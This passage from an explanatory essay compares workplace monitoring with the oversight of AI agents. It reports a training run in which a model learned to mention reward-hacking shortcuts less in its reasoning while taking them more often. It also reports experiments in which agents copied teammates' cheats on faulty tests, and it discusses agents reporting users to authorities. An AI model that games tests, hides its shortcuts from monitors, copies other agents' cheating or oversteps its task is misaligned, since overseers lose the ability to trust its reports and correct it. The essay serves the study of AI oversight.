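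The workplace evidence gives good reason to take that warning seriously. An accountant who finds two versions of a company's sales figures can ask a colleague and may learn that one is a forecast, but an agent usually has only the files that someone gave it. Because most users are not committing fraud, even an agent that rarely misjudges a file would make many false accusations over millions of tasks. An agent that emails the authorities directly also bypasses the reviewer who could have caught the mistake.

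People would probably react to an agent that reports on them much as they do to a monitor whose data go to their manager, and perhaps more strongly, because they had thought of the agent as their own tool. An engineer who expects the agent to report anything suspicious will give it fewer files, which makes it less useful and more likely to misunderstand the ones it has. An agent that first tells the user what looks wrong, and refuses to continue without a good explanation, avoids some of these problems but would also give a guilty user time to destroy the evidence.

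### Which lessons apply to the agents themselves

Whether a workplace finding carries over to agents depends on what caused it.

| Finding at work | Likely cause | Does it apply to agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Most alerts about rare problems are false | Arithmetic | Yes |
| Reports leave out the circumstances | Missing information | Yes |
| People neglect what the employer doesn't measure | Rewards for part of the job | Probably, if the measure affects training |
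| Truckers kept to their hours but drove faster | The reward for covering more miles remained | Probably, on the same condition |
| People learn shortcuts from colleagues | Shared norms and know-how | A similar pattern exists, but the cause may differ |
| Monitored people cheat more | Weaker sense of responsibility, or revenge | No established counterpart |
| Control over monitoring makes it seem fairer | Dignity and fairness | No established counterpart |
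| Hand-washing fell below its old level when tracking stopped | Possibly crowding out | No established counterpart |

The top two findings don't depend on how the watched party thinks or reacts, so they apply to AI agents too. If one agent task in 10,000 involves sabotage, most sabotage alerts will be false, as most alerts about employees leaking information are, because real cases are so rare. A command that deletes a thousand files looks alarming unless the monitor can see that someone asked for a clean-up.

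Agents have something like an incentive mainly during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader scores only part of what the developers want, training strengthens that part and may weaken the rest, much as a bonus does in the two-task model. The mechanism isn't quite the same, because a worker neglects the unmeasured task for lack of time and energy, whereas a model can neglect it simply because the scores don't reward it.

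A monitor that only reads a finished model's records doesn't change the model, so a company can watch an agent without rewarding or punishing it. This is almost impossible with people, because they know what a bad report might lead to. But developers can easily lose this separation between monitoring and training if they keep adjusting the training until the alerts stop. The resulting model will cause few alerts, but it may or may not behave better.

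### When a penalty reached the written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google ran into this problem by accident. A penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could raise its score either by reward hacking less or by mentioning it less.

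The model mostly mentioned its shortcuts less. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

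If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and left 112 unmentioned, the same 26% rise would bring the total to 1,260 at the end, with about 459 unmentioned. An overseer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In this example, the number of shortcuts the model mentioned falls only from 888 to 801, so it must also have used fewer or different words when it mentioned them.

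In a comparable run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant after the training process could no longer see the reasoning. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway as training went on. The first run was also small and was not part of any model that Google deployed.

The result resembles the invented hourly figures on the Chinese factory's whiteboard, because in both cases attaching penalties to a report made it less informative. But the worker invented those figures to keep managers away, while Google's figures can be explained without assuming the model had a similar intention. Training makes penalised text rarer whether or not the model represents what it is leaving out.

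The comparison also fails because a model keeps what it learned under a penalty after the penalty ends, until further training changes it. The worker could have written the true number the next day if managers had stopped complaining. A model's explanation of its behaviour is also less reliable than a worker's, because its written reasoning can leave out what produced that behaviour.

Google gives the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This policy resembles the earlier advice to keep trained listeners' ratings out of call-centre pay. For agents, the advice rests only on the fact that training reduces whatever it penalises, not on a theory of fear or pride. But following it means developers have to leave uncorrected some reasoning that they would prefer the model not to produce.

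### How cheating spreads among agents

Workers take cues from one another, as the factory's new recruits did and the hospital staff may have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, that tested whether AI agents also copy their teammates.

The agents worked on programming problems that each included one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade them to work around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. An agent that made its code pass the faulty test had cheated. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier work, usually marked as accepted or rejected. The table gives results for the model Vaid used most, gpt-5.6-luna.

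| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Teammates' honest work only | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, then a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

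The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The jump in cheating after an accepted cheat is far too large to be explained by differences between experiments, and Vaid confirmed it by randomly varying what agents saw. The high starting rate in teams came from telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid told agents working alone the same thing, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't told this.

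Some agents copied a cheat even after it was caught. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. A warning from an honest agent in the team's chat worked better, provided it came early. With one cheater in the record and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

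Vaid interprets acceptance as a group norm. Research on social influence has found that people follow what others do and are less likely to keep a rule after seeing a violation approved. The labels support this reading, because the code was identical and only the stated decision changed. But many agents also copied rejected cheats, which fits the simpler explanation that the cheat showed them code that passed when no honest solution could. Vaid considers both explanations, and both may be partly right.

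Human groups enforce norms through feelings and relationships. A nurse who skips the sanitiser may notice a colleague's look and care about it. The agents had no history with one another, and the experiments don't show that they cared about belonging to the team. The factory is probably the closer parallel, since workers there also passed on forbidden methods when the official ones could not meet the target. If so, an overseer who finds many agents cheating on the same task should first check whether the task could be done honestly. Telling agents that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% in one model and from 61% to 32% in another, but only from 95% to 81% in gpt-5.6-luna.

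Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. An employer can't assume that models will rank the same way on a different task.

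Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% when they posted warnings. These results came from one programming problem. On a second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task. All the experiments used programming tasks with one faulty test.

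Cheating has also spread in real use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses an incident in which agents used a message board to share ways of cheating. The foundation cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have attracted cheaters more than it led other agents to cheat. The same doubt applies to surveys in which monitored employees break more rules. Vaid avoids this problem by choosing which agents see the cheat, but the experiments can't show how often a first cheat appears in ordinary work.

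A company that tests its agents one at a time could therefore underestimate the problem. At the 7% rate for agents working alone, a team of 16 would contain about one cheater. If the system accepted that agent's work and the other 15 saw it, about 14 of them would also cheat, at the 94% rate. The safety team might then receive 15 alerts that look like separate failures but all stem from the first agent's cheating.

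Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes tests the agents can't see, and that warnings reach the team before then. Safety teams might also remove a rejected cheat from the shared record so that later agents never see it. Vaid did not test this, and a company doing it would have to keep a copy elsewhere so that investigators could find out whether an agent, a faulty test or a person's instruction started the problem.
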